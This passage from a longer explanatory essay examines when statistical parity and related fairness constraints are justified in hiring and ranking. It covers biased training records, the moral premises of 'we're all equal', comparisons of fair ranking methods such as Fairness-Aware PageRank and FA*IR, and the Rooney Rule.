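Yeom and Tschantz suggest choosing α through social research and public discussion. Since the panel's comparisons can't supply it, a firm should report its results over a range of α. The same arithmetic gives the highest possible accuracy for three policies when the recorded gap is 0.30, provided that every gap favours the same group:

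| α | True gap | Selection gap of 0 | Selection gap of 0.15 | Selection gap of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 92.5% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 92.5% | 100% | 92.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.225 | 88.8% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 85% | 92.5% | 100% |

A firm that knows nothing about α can limit its worst loss of accuracy to 7.5 points by allowing a selection gap half the size of the recorded gap. But if the groups are equal, this policy unjustifiably leaves B with a selection rate 15 points lower, which the firm may consider worse than a loss of accuracy. The firm can also report the value of α at which its decisions stop amplifying the gap. For example, a selection gap of 10 points amplifies the disparity unless at least a third of the recorded gap is real.

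Because α runs from 0 to 1, the α-hybrid assumption can't describe records that understate a real difference. The distances also ignore direction, so a rule that selected group B 15 points more often than group A would pass the same test as one that selected group A 15 points more often. Anyone who reports an α should therefore say which group each gap favours.

American employment law has a simpler tolerance, the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines issued in 1978. It treats a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's rate as a sign of disparate impact, the American legal term for indirect discrimination. The first screening rule in the trainee example would fail, since 38% divided by 52% is 0.73. Yeom and Tschantz describe the four-fifths rule as a relaxed form of statistical parity, but the law also lets employers justify a gap by business necessity. The law also limits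 how employers can remove a gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had thrown out the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order cannot repeal the civil rights statute that allows such claims, but employers should check the current status of the guidelines before relying on the four-fifths figure.

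### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy

Software that learns a selection rule from past records usually looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them. A developer can also require the rule to pass a fairness test. This normally reduces accuracy somewhat, but Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that it can restore the most accurate rule when the records are biased.

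The assumption is that the best possible rule selects the same share of groups A and B and is wrong equally often in both, with its mistakes falling at random. Group A's records are sound, but group B's omit some successful people or mislabel them as failures.

Suppose the best rule would select 90 people from B, of whom 60 would succeed and 30 would fail. If two-thirds of the successes are missing from the records, 20 successes and 30 failures remain. Software that minimises recorded mistakes will then reject all of these people, along with the rest of B, where successes are rarer still.

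Blum and Stangl show that equal opportunity, the half of equalised odds that requires equal true positive rates, can prevent this. Under this test, software that rejected everyone in B would have to reject everyone in A too, which would add many mistakes if A is large. The best rule still passes because B's successes went missing at random. If it would have selected 80% of them before any went missing, it selects 80% of those that remain.

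When people are missing but nobody is mislabelled, equal opportunity restores the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

where r is B's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate, and β is the share of B's successes that remain in the records. In the example, η and β are both one third. If B is a third of the population, the left side is about 0.19, so the constraint works. Blum and Stangl derive similar conditions for mislabelling and for both biases together. They also show that if B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, equal opportunity works however severe the two biases are, as long as some of B's successes remain correctly recorded.

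Full equalised odds works when successes are missing from the records but fails when the records mislabel them as failures. Suppose 50 of 100 people in B are good, the best rule selects exactly those 50, and the records mislabel 25 of them as failures. The records then show 75 failures, of whom the best rule selects 25, for a false positive rate of one third. In A, where no successes are mislabelled, the rate is zero. The errors in B's records therefore make equalised odds exclude the best rule. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that mislabelling damages the fairness of trained models considerably more than under-representation does.

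Statistical parity can fail for a different reason, which is that people are missing from the records. If 25 of the 50 good people in B are missing, the best rule selects the other 25 from the 75 people who remain. That is one third of B, compared with half of A. The rule fails parity in the records, although it would select half of each group in the population. A developer who wants parity should therefore check it on the real pool of applicants.

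Blum and Stangl seem too pessimistic when they say that parity has similar problems with mislabelling. Mislabelling removes nobody from the data, so the best rule still selects equal shares of both groups in the data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives conditions under which a parity constraint restores the best rule. If nobody is missing and the best rule makes no mistakes, these conditions reduce to 2rν < 1, where ν is the share of B's successes that the records mislabel. This always holds when B is a minority. The theorem is harder to trust when people are missing, because its conditions also hold in Blum and Stangl's counterexample, where the best rule fails parity in the records.

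A developer can also use the assumption that the groups are equal to repair the records, by giving B's recorded successes extra weight until B's success rate matches A's. Blum and Stangl show that this works for either bias alone but can fail when both are present. Suppose 100 people in B would succeed and 300 would not, the same proportion as in A. If 200 of the failures go missing and 50 of the successes are mislabeled as failures, the records show 50 successes among 200 people. The recorded success rate is still a quarter, so the developer sees nothing to correct, even though half of B's successful people are mislabeled.

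### Why equal base rates matter

All of this depends on equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group succeeds. Suppose the best rule selects 80% of A and 50% of B, and in each group is wrong about 40% of the people it selects and 40% of those it rejects. Its true positive rate is then about 86% in A and 60% in B, even with perfect records. Equal opportunity requires these rates to match, so the software must choose a worse rule. A rule that makes no mistakes would still be allowed, because its true positive rate is 100% in both groups whatever their base rates.

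Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, measured the effect in simulations with an equalised odds constraint. They removed 40% of the minority's successes from the records. When the best rule selected half of each group, the software learned almost exactly that rule. When the best rule selected 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the learned rule agreed with it on an average of only 42% of minority cases, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

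The constraint also needs a lot of data. Blum and Stangl's proof assumes unlimited records, so Akpinar and colleagues tested how many records a simple model with seven adjustable numbers needs, in a population that met the proof's conditions. Averaged over different amounts of bias, the learned rule matched the best one in 84% of cases after training on 300 records, 94% after 3,000 and 98% after 30,000. Even with 3,000 records, software without the constraint did better when 20% or less of the minority's successes were missing. A firm with mildly biased records on a few hundred former trainees could make its decisions less accurate by adding the constraint, even if its groups are equally skilled.

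## Asking whether equal outcomes are morally required

A firm can select equal shares of two groups, and can sometimes correct for biased records by doing so, without asking whether it owes the groups equal shares. Hertweck and colleagues think researchers often skip this question. In their view, the usual argument from "we're all equal" to statistical parity needs a moral premise that its supporters rarely state.

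### The missing premise

Hertweck and colleagues point out that Friedler and colleagues define fairness and non-discrimination in purely mathematical terms. It can be proved from these definitions that equal selection rates keep a ratio small, but not that anyone is wronged when the ratio is large. Readers can easily miss this because they take "fair" and "discriminatory" in their everyday senses.

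Hertweck and colleagues restate the argument as a rule and then revise it twice. Each version recommends parity if and only if both of its conditions hold.

| Version | The groups are equal in | The gap comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Present ability | Measurement bias |
| Extended | Inborn potential | Measurement bias or any life's bias |
| Restricted | Inborn potential | Measurement bias or unjust life's bias |

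The literal version rules out parity whenever bad schools have left one group with less skill, however unjust the schooling was. To assess whether that is right, Hertweck and colleagues ask why measurement bias is wrong. One answer appeals to merit. If two people contribute equally but a faulty measure records only one person's contribution, the other loses a reward they equally earned. This answer explains only why errors of measurement are wrong.

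Their other answer appeals to responsibility: people do not control how others mismeasure them, so they should not be worse off because of it. People do not control the family or neighbourhood they grow up in either, so the same reasoning covers life's bias and leads to the extended version. The extended version goes too far, since some differences in ability come from people's own choices. The restricted version does not correct for those differences, but applying it requires a view about which disadvantages are unjust.

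### Which disadvantages are unjust

Luck egalitarians hold that an inequality is unjust unless the people affected are responsible for it. Rawls accepts some inequalities that nobody chose. In his theory, people with different native talent and motivation can justly receive different rewards, provided that their social class at birth does not influence the result and that institutions do as much as possible for the least advantaged.

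Suppose two candidates for the managerial post both struggle to win over clients, one because of inborn shyness and the other because of a poor upbringing. A luck egalitarian would object to both disadvantages. A follower of Rawls would object to the one caused by upbringing but could accept the one caused by shyness. Hertweck and colleagues note that the two theories agree on many real cases, and that American society is very unjust under both.

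It is harder to say whether a whole group could justly fall behind. If two groups start with equal potential and members of one make worse choices far more often, something the individuals did not choose must explain the pattern. Hertweck and colleagues reply with the example of parents who read bedtime stories to their children. Some philosophers, though not luck egalitarians, think this never creates an unjust inequality, even if the reading raises IQ scores and is more common in some cultures.

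Hertweck and colleagues also describe a genetic disease that is more common in one population because that population descends from a small number of founders. Extra spending on screening for that population is a just form of life's bias because it offsets bad luck. The example shows that life's bias can be just, but not that groups with equal potential can justly end up unequal, because the groups in it start out unequal.

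Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, doubt that anyone can separate choice from luck even in one person's life. A child born into a circus family gets lessons through luck and improves through effort, and the lessons and effort reinforce each other. They describe how Roemer avoids this problem by comparing people only with others in similar circumstances. A poor applicant who does better than 90% of poor applicants then counts as the equal of a rich applicant who does better than 90% of rich ones.

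A college that admitted the top tenth of each group on this basis would satisfy statistical parity. But it would assume that the same rank reflects the same effort in both groups, which is the "we're all equal" assumption applied to effort. Khan and colleagues add that ranking people within groups gives no guidance on choosing between the best of one group and the best of another.

### An accurate test that should select unequally

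Hertweck and colleagues then look for cases where even the restricted rule fails. In the first, every child would have the same risk of a severe congenital disorder if all mothers breathed clean air. Discrimination has kept many mothers in the "green" group poor, so more of them live near factories whose pollution raises the risk. The groups have equal potential but differ because of an unjust life's bias, so the rule recommends parity.

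Doctors can cure the disorder by treating the mother during pregnancy, but the therapy gives the child migraines about once a month for life. They have a perfectly accurate test for the disorder. If 20 of 1,000 green pregnancies and 10 of 1,000 orange ones are affected, the test selects those 20 and 10 for treatment. To equalise the numbers treated, the doctors would have to leave 10 affected green children untreated, treat 10 healthy orange children, or do some of each.

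Every such change harms a child and helps nobody. As Hertweck and colleagues stress, this makes the argument stronger than a complaint about lost efficiency. A utilitarian may ask some people to accept a loss so that others gain more, but here nobody has any reason to prefer a less accurate decision.

Hertweck and colleagues consider several objections to their counterexample. One is that the case is unusual, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. Another is that the therapy is not good for everyone who might receive it, but the same is true of other decisions that researchers discuss. For example, a student may suffer at a university that is too demanding, and a parolee who reoffends may return to prison with a worse record. The last objection is that a concern for efficiency alone would also favour the accurate test. They reply that we still need a theory of why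 the efficient answer is the fair one in this case.

These replies defeat the rule, but we can learn little from the therapy case about a managerial post. There is enough therapy for everyone who needs it, and nobody else would benefit from it. A firm with one post and two capable candidates has to compare their claims, because it must turn away someone who would have benefited from the job. The accurate test also doesn't settle what society owes the green mothers, who still have a complaint about the pollution.

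### Equal chances without an injustice

The second counterexample supports the opposite conclusion. A model allocates rescue drones after a flood. Most orange people live in the crowded city and most green people in the suburbs. A flight to the city is more likely to save someone, so a model that maximises rescues might give orange people ten times the chance of survival that green people have. Hertweck and colleagues think the groups should have similar chances, because everyone trapped needs rescue equally and nobody deserves to drown because they live in a suburb.

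They then remove each condition of the rule. Perhaps some people are born with a disposition to live in cities, so the groups' potential differs. Perhaps nobody pressured anyone to live anywhere, and the groups live apart only because each mildly prefers neighbours of its own kind, which the economist Thomas Schelling showed can produce segregation. The case for similar chances seems just as strong in both situations.

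The obvious objection is that more people would die. If a flight to the city saves someone half the time and a flight to the suburbs saves someone one time in 20, moving 100 flights to the suburbs means 45 more people die on average. Hertweck and colleagues answer that hard questions of fairness usually arise because fairness conflicts with achieving the best total outcome. They settle for a compromise between the two and admit that this example is less robust than their first.

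The compromise supports a weaker conclusion than intended. It suggests that equal chances matter even without injustice, but not that parity must be fully achieved. A defender of "we're all equal" could also reply that the groups are equal in need, which is the quality that ought to decide who gets rescued. That reply would not carry over to hiring, where two candidates may need a salary equally but the firm is choosing on skill.

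### Who should make up for a disadvantage

Even if a candidate's disadvantage is unjust, it may not be the firm's job to make up for it. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes three views of equality of opportunity. On the narrow view, people who are similarly qualified now should have similar chances. On the broad view, society should give people of equal ability and ambition equal prospects throughout their lives. On the middle view, decision-makers should discount differences in qualifications caused by past injustice.

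The chapter treats statistical parity as a rough counterpart to the broad view. But on that view the government has to act, mainly through institutions such as schools, and taxpayers bear the cost. Unequal hiring rates may then be a sign that society, but not necessarily the firm, has failed some people. Khan and colleagues make a similar point about Rawls. His principle concerns people's opportunities to develop their talents from childhood, and it is too late to provide these when someone applies for a job. Researchers who use parity to express the principle also assume that talent and motivation are equally distributed across groups.

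A firm that wants to justify its correction therefore needs something like the middle view. Taken to its limit, that view could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it but could have if past conditions had been better. Khan and colleagues raise the same problem for employers, who need people with the right qualifications, not people who would have had them in other circumstances. The view is easier to accept when the employer can quickly teach what is missing, as might be true of the expected manner.

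The narrow view has its own problem, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls "discrimination laundering". An investment bank might give men larger portfolios and faster promotion than equally able women, then later fill a senior post strictly on experience. The women would have less experience because of the earlier discrimination, and the bank could cite that as a respectable reason for rejecting them.

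Khan and colleagues suggest a way to combine the views. In one of their examples, a software company sets a short coding task, draws lots among everyone who completes it, and trains the people it hires. Small advantages above the required standard then no longer affect who is hired. The lottery would not usually produce equal selection rates. If 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from the other complete the task, the people hired will on average be in the same 60 to 40 ratio. An employer can therefore take past disadvantage seriously without aiming for equal rates.

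### The defence of parity

Hardt, who helped write that textbook chapter, wrote in a blog post that any paper adopting parity as a general measure of fairness is "fundamentally flawed". Foulds and Pan (2020) respond to him in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*

Some familiar objections are that parity can be abused. A firm could satisfy it by choosing one group's members by lot, or by deliberately picking weak candidates from a disliked group so that their failure seems to justify rejecting the group later. Foulds and Pan reply that people who notice such behaviour can refuse to use the model or add further requirements, since no single measure prevents every wrong. The examples show that parity is not enough to make a process fair, but not that a process can be fair without it. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, finds the arguments in the two papers that did most to turn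 researchers against parity "rather weak".

The objection from merit is more serious. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) restates it as the concern that parity can give groups with different levels of merit the same expected outcome. Foulds and Pan answer that if unfair disadvantages produced the difference, removing it makes selection more meritocratic. This answer is right when the panel has underrated people. When bad schools have left them with less skill, it is right only if merit means what people could have become, and many employers will reject that definition.

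Foulds and Pan themselves advise against parity when a group difference is legitimate, when the main harm comes from mistaken predictions, or when a known third factor explains the gap. In 1973, for example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of male than female applicants to graduate study, although more than half of its departments admitted women at a higher rate. Women had tended to apply to more selective departments. Equalising the overall rates could have given women an advantage that their applications did not justify.

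Hardt had accepted that parity is reasonable in some applications, so the two sides disagree less than the phrase "fundamentally flawed" suggests. Much of their remaining disagreement is about what to do when nobody knows why a gap exists.

Foulds and Pan argue that if a gap is at least as likely to be unjust as not, removing it does less expected harm. A mistaken correction hurts the advantaged group, which usually has more resources to absorb the loss, while a mistaken failure to correct hurts the disadvantaged one. A short formula makes the argument easier to check. Let p be the probability that the gap is unjust, H_A the harm to the advantaged group if the firm removes a just gap, and H_B the harm to the disadvantaged group if the firm leaves an unjust one. Removing the gap does less expected harm if

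p > H_A / (H_A + H_B)

If the two harms are equal, p has to exceed one half. If H_B is twice H_A, it only has to exceed one third.

The weak point is that H_A describes a group, while a job goes to one person, and the person who loses it may be poorer than the person who gains it. Foulds and Pan discuss a version of this objection. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson compared American society to a race in which one runner has shackled legs and falls 40 yards behind. He argued that removing the shackles is not enough to make the race fair. Critics ask about runners who carried lighter burdens and are 10 or 20 yards behind, such as the children of white working-class families. A correction for another group does not help these runners and may lower their position.

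Foulds and Pan also say that American employment law requires organisations to justify disparities but not parity. This oversimplifies the law, since the employer lost in *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

### Meeting the target without helping anyone

Hertweck and colleagues conclude that we should judge a decision by how it distributes benefits and harms, as well as by what caused the gap. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy develop this idea in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) by adding a "utility space", which represents how much a decision helps or harms the person it affects.

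In the hiring example, all the applicants are qualified enough to benefit from an interview, so unequal interview rates mean unequal benefits. Parity is a reasonable aim there if the groups had equal potential and injustice held one back. In the medical example, treatment has severe side effects and helps only people who would otherwise fall ill, so equal treatment rates may spread the benefits unequally. The same decision can also matter more to some people than to others, as an interview usually does to someone who is out of work.

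The title refers to the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Weerts and colleagues imagine a disease that is equally common in two groups but often causes no symptoms in one of them, so doctors miss more cases there. Parity would require more diagnoses in that group, but the doctors have no evidence about which additional people are ill, so they could reach the target by treating healthy people.

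Another danger is levelling down, which means making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. If a model predicts less accurately for one group, developers can equalise the error rates by making some of the other group's decisions at random. In medicine this only adds mistakes, but in hiring it might help the first group, because each wrongly rejected applicant frees an interview for someone else. A qualified person would still lose that interview by chance.

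Equal approval rates can also hide unequal results. Suppose a bank lends to 50 of 100 applicants in each group, and 45 of group A's borrowers repay but only 25 of group B's do. The approval rates are equal, yet half of B's borrowers default and damage their credit. *When fairness metrics fail* (2024) proves that neither group is at a disadvantage if decisions and true outcomes, taken together, have the same distribution in both. Equal approval rates alone do not guarantee that this condition holds. A process can also fail the condition and still disadvantage nobody.

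If biased appraisals lower everyone's score in a group by the same amount, however, lowering the group's cut-off by that amount corrects the bias exactly. Weerts and colleagues regard this as restoring equal treatment, because a single cut-off would have held the group to a higher standard of real skill.

### What the candidates would have to accept

Suppose the correction raises a candidate from a poor family from 0.2 to 1.3, as in the earlier example, and a rival at 0.9 loses the post. The rival might object, on grounds of individual fairness, that the firm preferred someone with a weaker record.

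Binns argues that we can't judge this appeal until we know what caused the gap. If a college concludes that adversity costs one group's applicants an average of 100 points on the SAT, it can treat similar people similarly by counting a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other. If it thinks the gap comes from personal choices, it can compare the raw scores. The dispute is about the cause of the gap, and both individual and group measures can reflect either view. Binns concludes that a rejected applicant with a better raw score can complain of unfairness only if they reject "we're all equal".

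That is right if the panel underrates every member of the group by the same amount. But if the panel's bias against this candidate was −0.3 rather than the average of −1.1, the candidate's latent skill is 0.5, below the rival's 0.9. The rival can accept that the groups are equally skilled and still correctly object that the firm passed over the better manager.

The firm could answer that it did not know this, and that uncorrected scores would have misplaced more people from the other group. This defence is reasonable if the firm had no better evidence, but much weaker if it could have given both candidates a day's trial work and chose to rely on a group average instead.

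If the firm is making a moral allowance, the rival has more to accept. Suppose everyone agrees that the panel judged both candidates accurately. The rival would still have to believe that the other candidate could have become as skilled with a fairer upbringing, that the disadvantage was unjust, and that it still counts at this stage of a career. *Relative notions of fairness* describes the disagreement over this last point. Someone passed over may think that the differences arose during a fair competition, while the employer traces them to advantages from before it began.

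The rival could also appeal to desert, which the chapter distinguishes from merit. Merit is how well a person would serve the employer's aims. Desert depends on what someone has done to earn the opportunity, such as years of study that employers had suggested would count. This complaint is strongest when the firm introduces the allowance after people have applied.

The firm would have to accept a less skilled manager, at least for a while, and probably pay for training. If it will not bear any of this burden, it is asking one rejected candidate to bear the burden of an injustice that neither of them caused. It might instead create a second post, or help the poorer candidate prepare for the next vacancy. The successful candidate would need to do the job well enough to benefit from it, and to accept that the firm used a fact about their group to judge them.

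They might all accept the reasons and still object that the firm alone decided what caused the gap and how large the allowance should be. Binns thinks people can rightly question a decision-maker's power even when its assumptions are correct. The firm could partly answer this objection by publishing its assumptions before anyone applies and giving staff and applicants a real chance to dispute them.

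## Correcting a ranking or a shortlist

A firm that assumes its groups are equally skilled, and can justify acting on that assumption, still has to turn its panel's verdicts into a ranking that comes closer to people's latent skill. Ahnert and colleagues compared several ways to do this, first on simulated people whose skill they had set, and then on photographs of people whose ages they could look up.

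### The simulated panel

The simulation has 400 people in two groups of 200. Everyone's latent skill comes from the same normal distribution, and each member of the unprivileged group also gets a personal bias. The researchers set the Bradley-Terry-Luce model so that, on average, the stronger person wins 75% of comparisons and a privileged person beats an unprivileged one 75% of the time.

In each of 500 rounds, the program picks 20% of the people, pairs them at random and simulates a verdict for each pair. That makes 20,000 verdicts, or about 100 per person. Since 400 people can form 79,800 pairs, most pairs never meet. The researchers tried three ways of picking the 80 people for a round:

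- Random sampling gives everyone the same chance.
- Oversampling picks 60 people from the unprivileged group and 20 from the other. An organiser might do this to give a disadvantaged group more chances to compete.
- Rank-based sampling favours people who are already near the top.

### From verdicts to ranks

The simplest method they tested, David's Score, adds up wins and losses and gives extra credit for beating people who win often:

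score = w + w′ − l − l′

Here w is the sum of a person's winning rates against each opponent, and l is the sum of their losing rates. w′ is the same sum as w, but with each winning rate multiplied by that opponent's w, and l′ is the same sum as l, but with each losing rate multiplied by that opponent's l. Suppose Ann beats Ben 75% of the time, Ben beats Carl 75% of the time and Ann beats Carl 90% of the time. Ann's w is 1.65, her w′ 1.065, her l 0.35 and her l′ 0.415, so she scores 1.95. Ben scores 0 and Carl −1.95. The method is quick, but someone who meets only weak opponents can score too high.

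RankCentrality uses the whole network of comparisons. It simulates a walker who moves from person to person, usually from a loser to someone who beat them, and ranks people by how much time the walker spends with each. The walker would spend 69% of the time with Ann, 23% with Ben and 8% with Carl. *Rank Centrality* (2012) explains that people rank high if they beat other high-ranking people or many people. GNNRank trains a neural network on the same data, on the principle that people with similar results against the same opponents belong close together.

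Unlike these three methods, Fairness-Aware PageRank uses group membership. PageRank was designed for web pages and gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. For comparisons between people, each verdict becomes a link from the loser to the winner, and people pass their score along these links. In the fair version, everyone passes a fixed share of their score (half in this experiment) to each group. In an example from *Fairness-Aware PageRank* (2020), someone links to one red and four blue members. Each of the five gets an eighth of that person's score, and the remaining three eighths go to the red group, so each group receives half.

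The two groups therefore end up with the same total score whatever the panel decided. If the groups are the same size, this builds a form of "we're all equal" into the algorithm. The experiment did not include newer fair versions of PageRank, such as *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (2025) and *FairRARI* (2026).

The researchers also tried two ways of adjusting a finished ranking. FA*IR works down from the top and checks whether the protected group has fewer members than chance would easily explain. If the target share is half, according to *FairSearch* (2019), the first four places must include at least one protected person, the first seven at least two and the first nine at least three. The requirement starts at the fourth place because four tosses of a fair coin produce no heads about 6% of the time, which is below the method's 10% limit, while three tosses produce none 12.5%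 of the time. If a ranking fails, FA*IR moves up the protected group's highest-ranked members, so the order within each group stays the same. EPIRA makes as few swaps as possible to give both groups about equal visibility.

### Exposure and error

Ahnert and colleagues measure visibility as exposure, which gives most weight to the top of the ranking:

exposure of group G = (1 / size of G) × the sum of 1 / log₂(rank + 2) over G's members

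If ranks start at zero, the top four places are worth 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. When two privileged people take the first two places and two unprivileged people take the next two, the privileged group's exposure is 0.82 and the unprivileged group's is 0.47. The exposure difference, unprivileged minus privileged, is −0.35. The calculation of exposure does not include skill, so a ranking that put the weakest members of both groups first could still have a difference of zero.

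Their second measure compares the ranking with latent skill t. For each group G, they take every pair that includes at least one member of G:

error of G = √( sum of (t_i − t_j)² over pairs in the wrong order / sum of (t_i − t_j)² over all pairs )

An error of 0 means the order is perfect, and an error of 1 means it is completely reversed. Ranking two people of nearly equal skill in the wrong order adds very little to the error. The error difference is the unprivileged group's error minus the privileged group's.

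This difference is easy to misread because ranking two people from different groups in the wrong order adds to both groups' errors. Suppose each group has one person with a skill of 3 and one with a skill of 1, and the ranking puts both privileged people first. The privileged person with a skill of 1 is then above the unprivileged person with a skill of 3, which disadvantages the unprivileged group, but both groups have an error of 0.58, so the difference is zero. When the groups' skills are similarly spread, the difference comes almost entirely from mistakes within the groups. A firm that wants to know whether a whole group is ranked too low has to look at exposure or at the mistakes between groups.

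### Results of the simulation

| Method | Unprivileged group's exposure | Overall error | Error difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's Score, RankCentrality, GNNRank | Usually too low | Higher | Appears under rank-based sampling, least with GNNRank |
| Fairness-Aware PageRank | Slightly too high | Lowest without re-ranking | Close to zero |
| GNNRank, then FA*IR | About equal to the other group's | Lowest of all | Remains under rank-based sampling |
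| Any method, then EPIRA | About equal to the other group's | No better | No better |

Oversampling with David's Score or RankCentrality raised the unprivileged group's exposure, sometimes enough to remove the difference between groups. But RankCentrality did this by pushing the oversampled group to both ends of the ranking. Exposure depends mostly on the top, so it rose even though many members had moved too far down. The effect also faded as comparisons accumulated, and it depended on group sizes. If the unprivileged group made up less than 45% or more than 55% of the population, RankCentrality removed the difference only when more than 80% or fewer than 20% of the people sampled came from that group. Ahnert and colleagues advise against relying on oversampling. Its limits are to be expected, since additional comparisons from biased evaluators contain the same bias.

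Fairness-Aware PageRank raised the unprivileged group's exposure under all three sampling schemes and reduced the overall error, but it put slightly too many of the group near the top. Giving both groups the same total score does not guarantee them equal shares of the top places, because a group can reach that total with a few very high scores or many moderate ones. In one illustrated run, Fairness-Aware PageRank also made more mistakes than RankCentrality in ordering people within each group. The difference in error between the groups can therefore be small because both are ordered equally poorly.

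GNNRank followed by re-ranking had the lowest overall error, but the difference in error between the groups tended to grow. Re-ranking doesn't change the order within each group, so it can't remove a difference that arises from mistakes within the groups. It may even appear to make the difference worse, because the error is the square root of a fraction. Suppose mistakes between the groups contribute 0.11 to that fraction, and mistakes within them add 0.05 for the unprivileged group and 0.02 for the other. The errors are 0.40 and 0.36. If re-ranking cuts the 0.11 to 0.04, the errors fall to 0.30 and 0.24. Both groups' rankings are now more accurate, yet the difference has grown from 0.04 to 0.06. A firm should therefore check each group's error before rejecting a correction for widening the gap.

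When the 80 people were picked at random, GNNRank did little better than David's Score, which takes far less computing.

### Judgements of age

For real judgements, the researchers used photographs that online workers had compared by age in 250,249 pairs. After correcting the ages and matching men with women, they kept 4,806 of the 9,150 images. Workers picked the older person in 81.6% of comparisons, but picked the man in only 62.7% of comparisons between a man and a woman, so the bias was milder than in the simulation.

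The three methods that ignore sex put men too high and ranked women less accurately. Fairness-Aware PageRank again overshot, this time in favour of women. It also had higher error than the other methods, both overall and for women, the group it was supposed to help. The men and women had matching ages, so a false assumption of equality can't explain this. Ahnert and colleagues point to the milder bias and the sparse data, since workers had compared each pair only once. When there is less bias to remove, the weaknesses of a method designed for web pages matter more.

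The most accurate combination in the simulation was not tested on real judgements. The re-ranking software handles at most 400 people, and it crashed on the photographs. It is also unclear whether oversampling helped women's exposure here, because the paper's text reports that it did not, while the caption under the results reports that it did.

### What the experiment leaves untested

Neither dataset tests the assumption of equal skill, because the researchers built equality into both. Before they matched the ages, the men in the photographs were older on average, so an algorithm that equalised the groups would have treated part of a real difference as bias. Running the algorithm on the unmatched photographs would have shown how much harm a false assumption of equality does.

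The results also favour methods based on the assumption that the groups are equal, because the simulated groups are equal. Fairness-Aware PageRank, for example, gives both groups equal totals. The re-ranking method worked best with a target above one half, probably because its test allows a shortfall that might be due to chance. The researchers could identify the best target because they knew everyone's latent skill, but a firm would have to guess it.

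Age also differs from most skills in that bad schools or missed internships can't change it. The photographs can therefore show how well a method removes errors of perception, but not what happens when disadvantage has affected the skill itself.

*The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the missing test. One of its datasets has scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), India's leading engineering schools, on which women scored lower on average. The researchers treated the scores as true and multiplied the women's by about 0.8 to simulate a biased judge. They then estimated the multiplier by looking for the value that would make the two groups' distributions match.

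The estimated multiplier was 0.727, so the correction overshot by about 10%. A woman whose true score was 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 would get 0.40 from the biased judge and 0.55 after the correction. When the true multiplier was 0.6, the estimate was 0.547, and the correction again overshot by about 10%. But correcting for this larger bias still improved the ranking, from 0.970 to 0.985 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the milder bias, the ranking barely changed. So a false assumption of equality can do less harm than leaving a large bias uncorrected, at least when the real difference between the groups is modest.

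### Reserving a place

Many employers need only a few people to interview, not a full ranking. In 2002 the US National Football League (NFL) began requiring its teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coaching job. Companies have since copied this policy, known as the Rooney Rule. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when it would raise the average quality of a shortlist, contrary to the usual objection that it makes employers interview weaker candidates.

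In their model, a committee picks two finalists. There are α minority applicants for every majority applicant, and everyone's potential comes from the same distribution:

P(potential ≥ t) = t^−(1+δ), for t ≥ 1

This is a power law, which fits measures on which a few people score far higher than the rest, such as scientists' citation counts. If δ is 1, one person in 100 has a potential above 10. The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides each minority applicant's potential by β, which is greater than 1. If both finalists come from the majority, the rule replaces the weaker one with the minority applicant whom the committee rates highest.

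The arithmetic is simplest if the committee ranks every majority applicant above every minority one. Let z be the expected potential of the best majority applicant. The second-best has an expected potential of δ/(1 + δ) × z, and the best minority applicant has α^(1/(1+δ)) × z. The rule raises expected quality if

α^(1/(1+δ)) > δ/(1 + δ)

When δ = 1 and there are 100 majority and 36 minority applicants, the best majority applicant is worth z on average, the second-best majority applicant 0.5z, and the best minority applicant 0.6z. Reserving one of the shortlist's two places for a minority applicant therefore raises its average total from 1.5z to 1.6z. With only 16 minority applicants, the best of them is worth 0.4z on average, and the rule lowers the total to 1.4z.

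Another of their formulas gives only about a 46% chance that the minority finalist is stronger than the person replaced, even in the favourable case. The average still rises because some of those who gain a place are outstanding. An employer that judged the rule on two or three vacancies could easily conclude that it does not work.

If the committee's bias is less extreme, it will sometimes choose minority applicants unprompted, and those it passes over are more likely to be weaker. The reserved place then has to meet a stricter condition. With δ = 1, their general formula gives these thresholds:

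| Minority applicants per 100 majority applicants | Smallest β at which the rule helps |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 1.85 |
| 50 | About 2.9 |
| 36 | About 4.8 |
| 25 or fewer | None |

These biases are large. At a β of 1.85, the committee rates a minority applicant at only 54% of their true potential. The rule helps more readily when there are more finalists, because the last place on a longer list is worth less. The effect also depends on how potential is distributed. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if potential has an upper limit and the two groups are equally large, the rule helps under almost any bias once there are enough applicants.

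These results assume that both groups' potential comes from the same distribution. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that in many fields any real difference seems small compared with the bias, and that the case of equal distributions is the first to understand. But if minority applicants really had half the potential of other applicants, a committee that rated them at half would be right, and overruling it would lower the quality of the shortlist.

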